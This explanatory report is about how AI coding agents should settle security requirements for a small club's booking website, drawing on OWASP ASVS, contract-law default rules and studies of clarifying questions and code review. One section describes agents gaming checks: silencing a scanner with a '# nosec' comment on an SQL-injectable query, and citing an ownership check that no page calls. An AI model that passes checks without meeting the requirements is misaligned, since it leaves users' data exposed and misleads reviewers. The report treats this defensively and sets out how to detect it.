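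An agent can defend against both threats up to a point, and the security floor already includes the easiest protections. Beyond that, defending against each extra threat adds code, costs and restrictions, so someone has to decide which threats to defend against.

### Six possible deciders

| Decider | What it knows | What it lacks | What it loses if the site leaks data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Who will use the site and what they would mind | How attackers work and what the code does | Time and reputation, while members bear most of the harm |
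| The agent | Common attacks and the code it is writing | Facts about the club that nobody has mentioned | Nothing |
| The company that deploys the agent | Patterns across many requests and incidents | Facts about this club | Perhaps some customers |
| The user's own security team | The organisation's data, duties and past incidents | Time to examine every small program | A share of its employer's loss |
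| The standard's authors | Attacks on many kinds of application | Any knowledge of this program | Almost nothing |
| The legislator | Harm to people who had no say in the request | Technical detail and speed | Nothing directly, though voters may object |

The user has the strongest claim to decide the threat model, because it is the club's site, but a user who says nothing hasn't decided. In interviews reported in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), engineers who could name common vulnerabilities and describe good authorization practice still left security out of their first prompts to AI assistants, expecting to deal with it in review. The study calls this the prompting gap. The secretary's silence looks the same to the agent as an engineer's, but no one will review the secretary's code.

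The agent knows more about attacks, but it doesn't decide consistently. In the repeat experiment by Deng and colleagues, the flaw appeared in some but not all of three identical runs in 123 of 560 cases (22%). A club that leaves the choice to the agent is therefore relying partly on luck, even though some of these differences may be slips in the code rather than different views of the threat.

The company that deploys the agent can make the outcome depend less on luck by putting one rule in the agent's standing instructions. It can also take over the security steps that agents leave to users. Deng and colleagues call leaving these steps to users "responsibility misalignment", and it had caused four flaws in their experiment. These flaws returned in 7 of 12 runs when the prompt gave detailed technical instructions, in 1 of 12 with a short prompt, and in none of 12 when the agent had a security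 skill. Four flaws are too few for a firm conclusion, but only the company can install such a skill for everyone.

If there is a security team, it should decide the threat model, because it combines the user's knowledge with the agent's. In Farinha's manual, a security engineer has to formally approve an application's classification at L2 and L3. The tennis club has no such engineer, but a national tennis federation could do the job for its clubs, since hundreds of them probably want much the same site.

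A standard can't fill this gap, because its rules have to work for programs its writers will never see. Schwartz and Scott's *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* describes a similar limit on courts. When a contract leaves something out, courts use a small set of rules that depend very little on context. To calculate damages, for example, a court may need only the contract price and the market price. A standard can likewise include a rule about hashing passwords, which makes sense for both a tennis club and a bank. Who may see a receipt depends more on context, so the ASVS calls for a documented decision instead.

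Legislators can protect the club's members, who take no part in the conversation with the agent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, requires organisations to protect the personal data they hold in proportion to the risk, but someone still has to work out what that risk is for this club.

### Default rules in contract law

Lawyers have a theory for this kind of problem because contracts also have gaps. Courts fill those gaps with default rules, which the parties can replace by agreeing on something else.

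A common approach is to choose the rule that most parties would have chosen if they had discussed the matter, so that most people don't have to write the rule down. If an agent asked a thousand club secretaries whether strangers should be able to read members' phone numbers, nearly all would say no, so the agent can assume that answer. The method fails where there is no clear majority. For example, clubs probably differ on whether members can see who booked the other courts.

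Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner proposed another kind of rule, the penalty default, in their 1989 article *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) defines it as a rule that fills a gap in a contract in a way at least one party doesn't want. That party has to speak up to avoid the result, and so reveals information.

The usual example is the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, since the owners hadn't made clear that the delay would stop the mill. That rule gives customers with an unusual amount at stake a reason to say so in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. Without the rule, carriers would have to treat every parcel as if the stakes were that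 high.

According to Boardman, scholars have argued ever since about which legal rules, if any, are penalty defaults. The idea can still help in designing new defaults, but people may not respond to them as intended.

The theory suggests putting the burden on the party that knows more. The coding agent knows more about security, but the secretary knows more about the deployment, and an inconvenient default can prompt the secretary to share those facts. Two examples are the security floor's limit on outside connections and the rule that only the uploader can see a receipt. The secretary will run into both restrictions and can explain the problem without knowing anything about security.

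The agent knows more about attacks than the user, so another default should require it to disclose any protection it leaves out. Penalizing the agent has no effect because it has no money or reputation to lose, so the penalty has to fall on the company that deploys it. The company might have to repair an undisclosed omission free of charge.

An agent that secures a site only when the user asks puts the burden on the wrong party. A secretary who doesn't mention password hashing gets an insecure site, even though the agent knows about hashing and the secretary doesn't. This penalty doesn't even prompt the secretary to give more information, because the secretary can't see it until someone steals the passwords.

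Even a well-designed penalty default can fail if speaking up has a downside for the user. A user who learns that the agent adds stricter controls when a site has real members may insist that the site is only a demo. The agent should therefore check the claim against what it can see, such as a spreadsheet with three hundred plausible names and phone numbers.

Ayres and Gertner call rules that apply whatever the parties agree "immutable", and accept two reasons for them: protecting people inside the contract who can't protect themselves, and protecting people outside it. The second reason applies to the club's members, who never agreed to anything with the agent. Members who use the same password for email could lose their email accounts if the site leaks it, so the requirements that protect them shouldn't depend on the secretary's wishes. A limit on how many courts a member can book affects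 only the club, so the club can drop it.

### What AI companies tell their models and their users

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The 2025 editions tell models to look beyond the literal wording of an instruction to the intent behind it, and to consider the likely preferences of users, developers and third parties. When the intent is unclear, a model should generally make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It should not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor imply.

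Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to consider a user's deeper goals and unstated standards as well as the immediate request. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. When a request could cause harm, Claude should consider, among other things, whether the people at risk have consented.

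Both documents support treating basic security as part of a request that doesn't mention it, because a club that asks for a booking site presumably doesn't want one that leaks phone numbers. But they leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic's example about bugs is a poor guide to an agent's own code, because an agent should fix the flaws it writes, whereas pointing out a flaw may be enough in someone else's code.

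The companies' terms of service put most of the responsibility on the user. In the terms for individual customers in force in early 2026, both companies offered their services "as is" and warned that output could be wrong. They generally capped their liability at $100 or what the customer had recently paid, whichever was greater, although consumer law in some countries overrides such caps. OpenAI also told users to evaluate output before relying on it.

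These terms are also a default, but they work badly as a penalty default. They leave the loss with the secretary, who can't evaluate the code, while the company that can improve the agent's instructions pays little. The club's members aren't party to the terms, and if their data leak, they will probably complain to the club.

### Deriving requirements from a description

The agent can infer much of the threat model from what the site does, before asking anyone. If a function stores something valuable or accepts input from strangers, particular ASVS requirements are relevant. The table applies this method to the secretary's original request and lists what the request doesn't specify.

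| The site lets members | Requirements that follow | What only the club can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Hash passwords (11.4.2), limit guesses (6.3.1) | Whether a family can share an account |
| Book a court | Refuse forged requests (3.5.1), prevent double bookings (2.3.4), enforce documented limits (2.3.2) | How many bookings a member can hold, and who can cancel them |
| Look one another up | Keep typed text out of queries (1.2.4), control access to each field (8.2.3) | Whether members can see each other's phone numbers |
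| Upload a receipt | Limit file size (5.2.1), control file paths (5.3.2), check who owns the receipt (8.2.2) | Who besides the uploader can see it |

*Incorporating Verification Standards for Security Requirements Generation from Functional Specifications* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of derivation for version 4.0.3 of the ASVS. This is difficult because the description of a function and its security requirement often share few words. For example, a sentence about registering users should lead to a rule about checking passwords, even if the sentence never mentions passwords.

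The researchers set aside the requirements about the development process, which left 241. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, then generated ten functions for each requirement. After discarding weak matches, the researchers used 1,536 pairs to train a search model, which learned to give more weight to an informative word such as "registration" than to a common one such as "verify". For each new function, the search model returns five requirements. GPT-4 then checks whether each one applies and, if so, rewrites it for the program.

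The researchers tested the search model on 323 functions from three projects: an electronic wallet, a home network and a smart card system. Reviewers judged 172 of 214 sampled suggestions (80.4%) relevant. Without the training, the figure was 59.8%.

The reviewers, who came from a master's-level software engineering class, also found it hard to decide which parts of a standard apply. They worked in pairs, and their individual judgements matched the answer they later agreed on 85.1% of the time. Their first judgements had a consistency score of only 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

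The 80.4% is the share of suggestions that were relevant, not the share of relevant requirements that the model found. For a default, missing a requirement is usually worse than including an unnecessary one, because someone can delete the unnecessary one. A function that needs eight requirements can't get them all from five suggestions. The model also reads each function separately, which may be why it did worst, at 70.3%, on the smart card system, where many descriptions refer to other sections.

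*A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a simpler trigger. The agent would look for security-sensitive terms in the prompt, such as "file upload" or "SQL query", and add relevant security guidance. This could work for receipts, but the secretary will never type "SQL query". The request also doesn't mention the key that signs members' tokens, since the key exists only because of how the agent builds the sign-in system. The agent therefore has to derive requirements a second time, from its own design. The survey also suggests that the agent maintain a threat model and review it whenever the user adds a feature, which would catch the change when the club starts taking payments.

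### Asking, assuming and announcing

For the questions in the last column of the table, the agent can ask the secretary, choose an answer silently, or choose one and announce it.

Suppose a question takes *a* minutes of the secretary's time, an assumption has probability *p* of being wrong, and a wrong assumption wastes *C* minutes. Asking is worthwhile if *pC* is greater than *a*.

Suppose, with invented values, that asking about the members' phone numbers takes one minute (*a* = 1) and that either assumption has a 50% chance of being wrong (*p* = 0.5). If the agent wrongly assumes that members are happy to share their numbers, the complaints and repairs might take 500 minutes. The expected loss is 250 minutes, so the agent should ask. If it wrongly hides the numbers, somebody complains and the agent changes a setting, which takes perhaps one minute. The expected loss is then half a minute,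 less than the time it takes to ask, so the agent can hide the numbers without asking, even though it is just as unsure.

The agent should still announce what it assumed, for example by writing, "Members can see each other's names but not phone numbers. Tell me if you want to change that." An announcement takes a few seconds to read and doesn't hold up the work, but it is easy to ignore, especially when it is one of forty. The agent doesn't need to announce that it hashes passwords, because hardly anyone would object and the secretary couldn't judge the choice anyway.

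Announcing an assumption is enough only if the assumption does no harm when nobody reads the announcement. "Anyone can currently open the receipts, so you may want to restrict this" tells the secretary about a flaw without fixing it.

It is better to ask when the secretary knows the answer and a wrong guess could do serious harm. Examples are whether the site will take card payments and whether any members are children. The answers change the threat model, and no cautious setting can replace them.

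### Experiments on clarifying questions

Agents can gain a lot by asking questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, a language model that had the full requirements, before building the software. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the software passed every test.

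| Information available to the agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions asked before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Answers to questions asked before and during coding | 26% | 13% |
| The complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking may help less with ordinary requests. The tests required particular input and output formats, so an agent that didn't ask could fail by guessing a format wrong.

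Surprisingly, the agents did worse when they could keep asking questions while they worked. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. For the tennis club, this favours asking a few questions at the start over interrupting at every page.

The agents also stopped asking too soon. On average, the nine models in the main experiment got full answers on only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents later described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time.

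Asking questions costs little in computing. The average computing bill for asking them and writing the code ranged from about $0.10 to $11 per task. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks at an average of $5.39. A real client's time would probably be the larger expense, but these figures leave it out because the client was simulated.

Unlike a real secretary, the simulated client also had a complete specification to consult and a second model to check its replies. The second model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision, and just over half of those were wrong.

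Too many questions can burden the user. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from software bug reports, which reduced an agent's success at fixing the bugs from 43.8% to 23.7%. They trained a small model to ask about the missing information. With its questions, the agent fixed about 37% of the bugs, as many as with questions from OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per bug, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. Beyond a certain number, more questions often didn't improve the results or made them worse.

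*Curiosity by Design* (2025), a study of a coding assistant that asks questions first, reports that unnecessary questions do little harm and don't noticeably reduce the quality of the answers. The two findings can both be true, because an extra question may waste the user's time without making the answer worse. A language model played the user in both studies, so neither shows when a real person would lose patience.

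The wording of the question also matters. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that users can more often answer questions about behaviour they can observe than questions about a program's internal state. The secretary can't say how long a session token should remain valid, but does know whether members will use a shared computer at the clubhouse, which informs the same decision.

*CONTRA* (2026) found that methods that let the model decide when to ask the user often miss necessary questions. Its own method has the agent first collect possible questions, then drop those that are irrelevant or that the user has already answered. For all four coding agents in the study, this worked better than the other methods tested.

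None of these experiments focused on security questions, which may be harder for an agent to think of. *ClarEval* (2026) removed so much from programming problems that nobody could write correct code without asking, and told the agents to ask if anything was unclear. Li and colleagues also told their agents to ask. A request that doesn't mention security includes no such instruction, and the agent can finish the site without asking. A company that wants its agent to ask about security should therefore give it the questions to ask.

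### When the user wants less security

Silence is easier to handle than a request for something unsafe. Suppose the secretary writes, "Store the passwords so that I can read them. Our older members keep forgetting theirs." This breaks the security floor, and the agent can't treat it as a gap in the request because the secretary has said how to store the passwords.

Agents sometimes follow insecure instructions. The repeat experiment by Deng and colleagues included four flaws that came from such instructions. These flaws returned in 1 of 12 runs with the mid-range model, 4 of 12 with the stronger model and 8 of 12 with the weaker one. Asking for production-ready code greatly reduced flaws from unstated rules but didn't help here, as the flaws returned in 3 of 12 runs. With a security skill, they didn't return. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a general request for quality doesn't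 override a specific request for something unsafe.

One reply is that adults may take their own risks, as they do when they climb mountains or lend money to relatives, and a coding agent shouldn't lecture them about a tennis site. If the agent refuses, the secretary may use a less careful one, and the members still won't have been warned.

This is a good argument when only the user bears the risk. Someone who wants an unencrypted diary program on their own laptop should get one, perhaps with a sentence about what happens if the laptop goes missing. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should generally favour a person's autonomy when they ask for help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves.

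But the passwords belong to three hundred other people. The secretary can accept a risk to their own account, but not to a member's email. Even a committee vote wouldn't give every member's consent, because those who disagreed or were away would still have their passwords exposed. Consent is more convincing when each person can refuse separately, as when a member ticks a box to show a phone number.

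The agent should therefore decline to store readable passwords, but it should still solve the problem behind the request by giving members who forget their passwords an easy way to choose new ones, such as an emailed link. This also saves the secretary from having to look passwords up. The agent can build the rest of the site as planned.

A minimum standard with no exceptions would also block some legitimate work. OWASP publishes Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure training website that Deng and colleagues used to test their auditing method. A teacher who asks an agent for a similar site wants the flaws, and the agent can build them in, provided that the site uses invented data and accepts connections only from the class's computers. If the same site held data about the club's real members, the agent would need to refuse.

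Whether a user may accept a risk depends on who bears it. An organisation's security team may accept a risk to the organisation's own systems, and the club may leave its bookings open to abuse by members who want to book every Saturday, but neither can waive protection for outsiders. If the agent can't tell whose data a program will hold, it should assume that some of it belongs to other people, an assumption that a user working alone can correct in one sentence.

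## Writing the default down and checking the delivered code

A coding agent needs the default in writing before it starts, and a reviewer needs the same text afterwards to judge the code. The clause below is a proposal for the tennis club's pilot, the version of the site that has a public address and real members.

### A clause for the booking site

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Standard and version | The website follows OWASP ASVS 5.0.0. The image reader also follows the rules of the SEI CERT C Coding Standard, 2016 edition. |
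| Level | The site meets every applicable L1 requirement and, from L2, 1.4.1, 1.5.2, 2.3.4, 8.1.2, 8.2.3, 11.4.2, 16.3.1 and 16.5.1. It also keeps secrets out of source code (part of 13.3.1) and requires multi-factor sign-in for the secretary and the treasurer (part of 6.3.3). |
| Assumed deployment | The site has a public address and about 300 members. It holds names, phone numbers, passwords and receipts, but takes no card payments. The likely attackers are strangers on the internet and curious members. |
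| Exclusions | The clause doesn't cover the hosting company's servers or the club's email service. The site doesn't claim to meet L2. |
| Evidence | For each applicable requirement, the agent reports "met", "not met" or "not checked". For each one met, it gives the file and line and a check that someone else can repeat. It lists the requirements that don't apply, with reasons, and gives the secretary the access rules in plain language. |
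| Exceptions | The agent records the requirement, the reason, who bears the risk, who accepted it and when the exception ends. Nobody can waive the security floor for other people's data. |

If the written default doesn't give the ASVS version, people can look up the wrong rule. Edgescan (2026), a security testing company, offers a report that maps its findings to ASVS 5.0, but the description of that report lists authentication under chapter V2 and access control under V4. In version 5.0.0, those subjects are in V6 and V8.

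The level and the list of additions determine how much security the club gets, since L1 alone is too weak for a site with passwords and the club can't maintain all of L2.

The third row states the assumed deployment so that readers can tell when the clause no longer fits. If the club starts taking card payments, the site needs a new classification, but without that row the old report would still look valid.

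The exclusions prevent arguments after a break-in. If an attacker guesses the password to the club's account at the hosting company, the clause shows that nobody had checked that account. But the clause also needs to list what it covers. OWASP's *監査と認証*, an unofficial Japanese translation of the chapter on assessment and certification in ASVS 5.0, tells verifiers to define the scope by what it includes and to give their view of the reasons for leaving requirements out.

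In the same chapter, OWASP wants an ASVS report to summarise every requirement checked, including those that don't apply. A traditional penetration test report lists only the problems found, so a short one can mean either that the site has few problems or that the tester checked very little.

An unrecorded exception looks like a mistake to the next agent that edits the site, if the agent notices it at all. Suppose the club accepts having no log of failed sign-ins until its hosting company offers storage in March. If the club records that decision, the next agent can read the record and add the log then.

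### What each kind of check can settle

NIST (2021) recommends eleven techniques for verifying software, including threat modelling, automated tests, static scanning and searches for hard-coded secrets. The table shows five kinds of check applied to the club's site.

| Check | Good for | Poor for |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Finding a query built from raw text (1.2.4) | Whether the right member sees receipt 118 |
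| Tests that attempt misuse | Whether an uploaded file's name can point outside its folder (5.3.2) | An attack that nobody thought to test |
| Attack on the running site | Whether the live sign-in page limits guesses (6.3.1) | How the site stores passwords |
| Review by a second model | Finding pages that skip a permission check (8.3.1) | Whether members want to share phone numbers |
| Human review | Whether the written access rules are what the club wants (8.1.1) | Reading every line at a price the club can pay |

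Static analysis contributed to about half of the findings that Andročec confirmed. Its true detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws remained undiscovered. The method is weakest on access control. According to OWASP's *Top 10-2017 A5-Broken Access Control* (2017), both static tools and tools that attack a running site can detect when access control is absent, but can't verify that it works when present.

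Misuse tests can fill part of this gap, because the person who writes them knows who should be refused. Yardeni lists unit and integration tests among the uses of the ASVS. Once a test exists, the agent can rerun it after every change, so it is a good way to catch a later edit that removes a protection.

Attacking the running site also tests its settings, which tests of the code alone can miss. This method suits some requirements very well. For example, one ASVS requirement is that every response include a header describing its content type. ZAP (2021), an open-source project whose tool attacks websites, published a script that checks this simply by looking for the header.

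In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested less visible protections in sign-in systems written by coding assistants. They tried lists of passwords at the sign-in page, reused stolen session cookies and submitted forged forms. They also read the source code by hand, because attacks can't show everything about how a site handles passwords.

A failed attack can mean that the attack never reached its target. In Farinha's three BaxBench experiments, 16 of the 84 applications written without security requirements didn't complete all their security tests. With his requirements, 31 of 84 didn't, because stricter applications rejected the inputs that the attacks needed. For example, a security test that had to sign in got no result from the application that rejected extra fields. Counting such an application as either secure or insecure would be wrong.

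### How reliable reviewers are

Deng and colleagues' audit roughly measures how often AI reviewers raise false alarms. The researchers confirmed 56% of the distinct vulnerabilities their agents first reported, and 92% of those that remained after another agent had tried to demonstrate them. Requiring a demonstration made the reports much more reliable, but it may also have removed some real flaws.

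Missed flaws are harder to count, and a model that only reads code can be too lenient. The judge in Farinha's DualGauge experiment was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One program without an upper limit ran on a huge input until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds, but the judge still marked it as passing a test for endless loops. The judge also wrongly failed two pieces of cryptographic code that were identical to their counterparts in the comparison group. Farinha didn't audit the judge's passes for leniency, so these cases don't give an overall error rate.

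A reviewing model also needs to see the right amount of code. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (Yarotskyi, D'Abruzzo Pereira and Campos, 2026) tested five models on whether 42 Java functions followed 16 OWASP practices for validating input. A function may look unsafe because it leaves validation to a helper function that the model can't see, but adding too much surrounding code introduced noise in the study. Strict definitions of "followed" and "not followed" made the assessments more reliable. The models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, are old, but a current reviewer would probably also benefit from a clear pass condition.

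The agent that wrote the code can do a first review itself. Singh and colleagues gave coding assistants NIST's sign-in guidelines and told them to list which ones their own code met fully, partly or not at all, and then to fix the gaps. This worked better than supplying the guidelines once at the start. Their conclusion that comprehensive security strictly requires such a second pass is too strong, because they tested only one kind of application. They also didn't test a second pass without the guidelines, so the extra attempt alone might explain some of the improvement.

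Asking for "production-ready" code more than halved the return of known flaws in Deng and colleagues' experiment, but Singh and colleagues' study also suggests that the club can't rely on that phrase alone. All of their initial prompts included it, yet without the NIST guidelines, the assistants consistently left out important protections, such as limits on password guesses.

Human reviewers can ask the club what it wants, but they make mistakes too. In the study by Lian and colleagues, pairs of software engineering students often disagreed at first about which ASVS requirements applied to a function. Human review also takes a lot of work. According to NCC Group's *Improving your application security with the OWASP ASVS*, testing against every requirement in an earlier version of the ASVS would take person-months. Most of the security firm's clients use a small subset, and one programme had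 a baseline of about 20 requirements.

It makes sense for the club to reserve human review for the few requirements where a mistake would expose other people's data, and for the access rules, which the secretary can check without reading any code.

### How much tools can cover

OWASP says that tools "cannot comprehensively detect, test, or protect against the OWASP Top 10". Besides insecure design, it points out that a penetration tester may only be able to set off alarms in a test environment, which organisations rarely monitor the way they monitor the live one. The tester then learns little about whether anyone would respond to a real attack. NVISO advises customers not to order a penetration test "according to the Top 10".

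OWASP calls the ASVS the only acceptable choice for tool vendors, but tools can't cover all of the ASVS either. According to a passage in the standard quoted by AppCheck, which sells a scanning tool, automated tests can handle a large majority of L1 requirements, but most requirements overall don't suit automated penetration testing. The passage seems to describe the older L1, which OWASP designed for testing from outside the application.

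The security firm Bishop Fox examined what access a tester needs for each of the 278 requirements in an earlier version. Almost all L1 requirements could be checked with only a penetration test. Checking L2 and L3 requirements took a mix of penetration tests, documents and access to infrastructure such as logging systems.

In version 5.0.0, 21 of the 253 requirements at L2, or 8%, are documentation requirements. Tools can't settle these, because they can't determine whether a document reflects what the club wants. The total share that tools can't settle must be larger, since many other requirements depend on these documents.

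For CERT, the best available figure is still Vector's 51.7% of the C guidelines, and even a checker that fully supports a guideline may miss some violations of it.

### Passing the check without meeting the requirement

An agent can make a check pass while leaving the danger in place, even without intending to deceive. If it is told to remove all warnings, it may find the quickest way to do so.

Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security mistakes, normally skips lines with the comment `# nosec`. An agent could therefore silence the warning about the club's search box:

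```python
query = "SELECT name FROM members WHERE name = '" + text + "'"  # nosec
```

If a comment tells the scanner to skip a vulnerable line, the scan reports no problem, but a stranger can still attack the database. These comments have a legitimate use, since scanners raise many false alarms. A reviewer can run Bandit with `--ignore-nosec`, which ignores the comments, and ask for a reason for each one.

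A protection can also exist without doing anything:

```python
def may_read(member, receipt):
    return receipt.member_id == member.id

def show_receipt(member, number):
    return find_receipt(number).file
```

The first function correctly checks who owns a receipt, so a test of that function would pass, and a reviewer who searches only for an ownership check would find one. But the second function never calls the first, so every member can open every receipt.

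A compliance table can hide both problems. An agent might write "8.2.2: met, `may_read` checks the owner", which sounds like evidence, but the reader can't tell from it whether any page uses the function.

Farinha reports that in two of 371 verdicts, the judging model cited a requirement number in a code comment as its reason for passing the code. Farinha also describes a task that called for hashing a password with a fixed, and therefore predictable, salt. The program passed all its security tests. A reviewer who looked only for a hashing function would also miss this flaw.

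Farinha also checked how well comments in AI-written code matched the code itself. In one experiment, 27 of 28 applications cited requirement numbers, 468 times in total. Four of those citations used numbers that the model had never received. For 15 requirements that a text search could check, 192 of 202 citations (95%) were in files that contained the relevant control. A text search can't show that a control works, so the share backed by a working control may be lower. These results don't show how often agents silence warnings or leave validation functions unused.

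Sometimes the rules allow an application to pass in name only. Under early ASVS guidance, an application met a Level 1 requirement if it passed the scanning tool's signatures, the patterns the tool looks for. OWASP's *Some Guidance on the Verification Process* required the verifier to explain what those signatures did, so that readers could judge how much a pass was worth. The same explanation would be useful in an agent's report.

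dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA-Security*, proposes a stricter way of running an audit. The design has 95 checks in 16 areas, such as authentication and file uploads. An agent has to claim a task before working on it, and can complete it only by submitting verification evidence in a fixed format. Each finding needs a check number, a result and evidence from the code or settings. A separate program rejects submissions that break the rules and keeps a permanent log of the rest.

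This would stop an agent from skipping a task or leaving the evidence column empty. The agent could still submit the unused `may_read` function as evidence, because the program checks only the form of the submission. Dos Santos Filho acknowledges that models can still misread code, and that weak checks lead to a well-organised but weak audit. He proposes testing the design on at least two projects and comparing it with an ordinary request for a security review.

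### A real pass for receipt 118

Requirement 8.2.2 is a good example because violating it can cause great harm. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* warns that flaws of this kind are common, are hard to prevent outside the development process and have exposed the data of millions of people.

The evidence should start with the rule: "Only the member who uploaded a receipt and the treasurer can open it." The secretary has to confirm the rule, because otherwise the agent is testing the code against its own guess.

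Next, the agent lists every way to get a receipt from the site, with the line of code that checks permission for each. The list might include the receipt page, the preview image and the treasurer's export of all receipts. An agent can easily protect the first and forget the other two.

The agent then signs in as different people and requests receipt 118, which member 57 uploaded:

| Person | Correct result |
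|---|---|
| Member 57 | The receipt |
| The treasurer | The receipt |
| Member 42 | A refusal |
| A visitor who hasn't signed in | A refusal |

The first two rows matter as much as the others, because a site that had crashed or that showed receipts to nobody would still pass the last two.

To confirm that the test exercises the ownership check, the agent can temporarily remove the check and run the test again. Member 42 should now get the receipt, and the test should fail. If the test still passes, something else, such as an expired session, is refusing the request, and the first result didn't show that the ownership check works. This procedure would also show that the `may_read` function above provides no protection, because removing it changes nothing.

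Finally, the reviewer should repeat the four requests at the live address, trying the file's direct address as well as the receipt page. The hosting company's web server might serve the whole upload folder directly, in which case a member could download the file without going through the agent's code.

A reviewer can use this evidence to repeat the check without trusting the agent. The list may be missing some addresses, so the reviewer should compare it with the site's own list of routes.

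### Finding no weakness and meeting the requirements

A clean scan shows that a tool found none of the problems it looked for, not how many of the club's requirements the site meets. Edgescan states this limit and reports only on ASVS controls for which its data contain positive or negative evidence. If such a report doesn't mention 8.2.2, the club can't tell from it whether the site meets that requirement for its receipts.

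Benchmarks have the same limit. BaxBench runs between one and four security tests on each application and covers 13 types of weakness in all. Farinha argues that researchers should also measure conformance, the share of applicable requirements that the code satisfies, with a link from each requirement to the code that implements it:

Conformance = requirements met / requirements that apply

The club's clause covers at most 75 requirements: 65 from L1, eight from L2 and parts of two more. Suppose all 75 apply, and the agent shows that the site meets 60, finds that it fails five and can't check ten. The demonstrated conformance is 60/75, or 80%. If the agent left out the ten unchecked requirements, it could report 60/65, or 92%, so the clause has a separate result for "not checked".

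The percentage weights all requirements equally, though some matter more than others. A site could meet 74 of the 75 and still show every receipt to every member. The club therefore needs to know which requirements the site failed, and the minimum security standard can't depend on an average.

The value of conformance also depends on having the right list of requirements. The application that was open to malicious search patterns in Farinha's test could have met all 41 of its requirements. Searching for weaknesses is useful because it can reveal a danger that the list left out.

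Some evidence suggests that code that follows good practices tends to have fewer known flaws. Yarotskyi and colleagues combined their models' judgements into a score that could distinguish secure versions of web services from vulnerable ones. But the known flaws were all SQL injection, and the practices all concerned input validation, which is closely related to SQL injection. The study doesn't show that a high score would predict safety from a different kind of flaw, such as a member opening someone else's receipt.
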